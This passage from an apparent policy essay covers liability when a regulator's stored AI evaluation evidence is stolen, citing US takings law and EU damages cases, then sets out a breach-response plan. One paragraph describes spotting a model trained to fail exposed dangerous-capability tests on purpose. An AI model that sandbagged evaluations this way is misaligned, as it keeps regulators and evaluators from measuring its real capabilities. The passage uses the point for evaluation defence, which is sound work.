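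The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, but the strength of Monsanto's claim depended on when it had submitted the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law expressly guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on it. Before October 1972 Monsanto had no such guarantee, and the Court did not accept the Trade Secrets Act as a substitute. After September 1978, Monsanto submitted data under a law that specified how the agency could use and disclose it.

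A company whose submission was covered by an express promise would still have to show that the government had taken it. A hacker's theft is hard to call a taking, because the government neither uses the secret nor chooses to release it. Courts generally ask whether the government meant to take the property, or whether the loss was the direct, natural or probable result of something it did deliberately. In a 2018 case about flooding near New Orleans, a federal appeals court held that the government's failure to act can't be a taking.

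The company could reply that the agency did act when it made the company hand over the secret and then stored it on a system that officials knew to be unsafe. That argument might have a chance if intruders were already in the system and officials kept adding files. In an ordinary case, a judge would probably treat poor security as negligence. If the annual risk of a breach is about 2%, as in the earlier illustrative model, theft is not the probable result of storing a file. No court seems to have accepted the takings argument for a hacked submission.

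### Claims against the European Union

Article 340 of the EU's main treaty requires the Union to pay for damage that its institutions or staff cause in their work. Under the Court of Justice's test in *Bergaderm* (2000), the claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule intended to give it rights, actual damage, and a direct link between the two. If the institution had a choice about how to act, it must have manifestly and gravely exceeded the limits of that choice.

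The EU courts have awarded damages for failing to keep information confidential. Stanley Adams gave the Commission evidence against his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission handed over documents that helped Roche identify him, and failed to warn him when it learned he was in danger. Swiss police arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay only half his losses because he had also been careless. A developer could cite this case to argue that the Commission must warn it after a breach, even though no regulation clearly requires a warning.

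In 2011 a company also won damages, when the General Court awarded the Italian manufacturer Idromacchine €20,000 for harm to its reputation. The court found that the Commission had broken the duty of professional secrecy by publishing a decision that portrayed Idromacchine as unable to supply goods that met the required standards.

A claim over a hack would be harder to win. The AI Act's flexible security standard leaves the Commission considerable choice in how it secures files. A developer would need evidence of a failure such as ignored alerts, and the Commission would hold most of that evidence. If the system's records were poor, the developer might not be able to prove that the intruder had opened its file. Another obstacle would be that the intruder, rather than the Commission, directly caused the harm.

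People whose personal data was stolen in a hack may find it easier to sue than a company claiming under Article 340, which normally has to prove the failure. In a 2023 case about the hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice ruled under general data protection law that the body holding the data must prove its security was appropriate.

EU bodies should not hide incidents to avoid claims. Under Regulation 2023/2841, notifying an incident does not in itself increase a body's liability, but it does not protect the body from the consequences of poor security.

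### No known payment to a hacked company

No public record seems to show a regulator or its government compensating a company for an outsider's theft of its confidential submission. Idromacchine won damages for information the Commission itself had published. EMA recovered its own costs from an insurer, but no payment to the vaccine makers is publicly known. Some companies may have settled privately, and some may have decided not to sue an agency that would be judging their next product.

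Legislators could make governments pay the affected company a fixed sum after a breach, without requiring it to prove fault. That would give regulators a financial reason to collect less and delete sooner. But taxpayers would bear the cost, and any sum they would tolerate might be tiny compared with the value of a frontier model's weights. A quick warning would cost much less and could prevent some of the harm.

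### Responding to a theft of AI evaluation evidence

Suppose a regulator's security team finds on a Monday morning that an intruder opened a developer's Model Report on Saturday, along with 200 unreleased test tasks. While the team cuts off the intruder's access and preserves the logs, the regulator could respond in this order:

1. The regulator phones a named contact at the developer within the hour, because the intruder may be reading its email. The caller lists the files the intruder opened and explains what is still uncertain.
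2. The regulator and the developer establish which version the intruder has, using filing dates and hashes. An older version may describe weaknesses that the developer has already fixed.
3. Whoever wrote the test tasks withdraws them and tells every evaluator that uses them. Scores from before Saturday remain usable, but later ones are suspect.
4. The developer repairs the exposed safeguards. If that will take weeks, it restricts the affected features or limits who can use them. The regulator warns other developers whose models may have the same weakness, without naming the first one.
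5. If a false version appears in public, the regulator and the developer correct it together and say exactly what is wrong with it. EMA's ten-day delay in explaining "manipulated" shows why the first statement needs to be precise.
6. The regulator opens another channel for submissions, which it has agreed with developers and tested beforehand.

Some of the developer's options for limiting the harm work only if it learns of the breach early. If the stolen report described how the developer guards its weights, the developer can change the guards' routine, replace passwords and watch for anyone probing those defences, but this helps only if the thief has not yet copied the weights. The developer can also postpone a release that relies on an exposed safeguard, if it hears of the breach beforehand.

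Suppose a filter takes six hours to repair and the thief needs two days to work out how to exploit the weakness. A developer told of the theft on Monday morning can finish the repair that afternoon, just about in time. The banks got their letter 62 days after Microsoft warned the OCC. A similar delay would give the thief about two months to use the weakness.

An evaluator could still use the withdrawn tasks by mixing a few of them with new tasks of similar difficulty. A model that completes half the new dangerous tasks but none of the exposed ones may have been trained to fail them. This is only a clue, because the two sets may differ in ways the evaluator missed.

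The police may want the regulator to stay quiet while they watch the intruder. A short delay could be reasonable for a stolen test task, but is much harder to justify for a description of a developer's defences. The regulator could compromise by telling only two or three people at the developer, who would have to keep the breach secret and, if the company is listed, avoid trading its shares.

The alternative channel matters because regulators need some evidence before the investigation finishes. For example, a developer may have to meet the EU Code's two-day deadline for the most urgent incident reports while the AI Office's usual platform is offline. The developer could upload an encrypted report to a separate system. Officials could read less urgent documents at the developer's office, as the OCC's examiners did at the banks. The regulator should also let developers check the repaired system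 before they return to it, and extend routine filing deadlines in the meantime.
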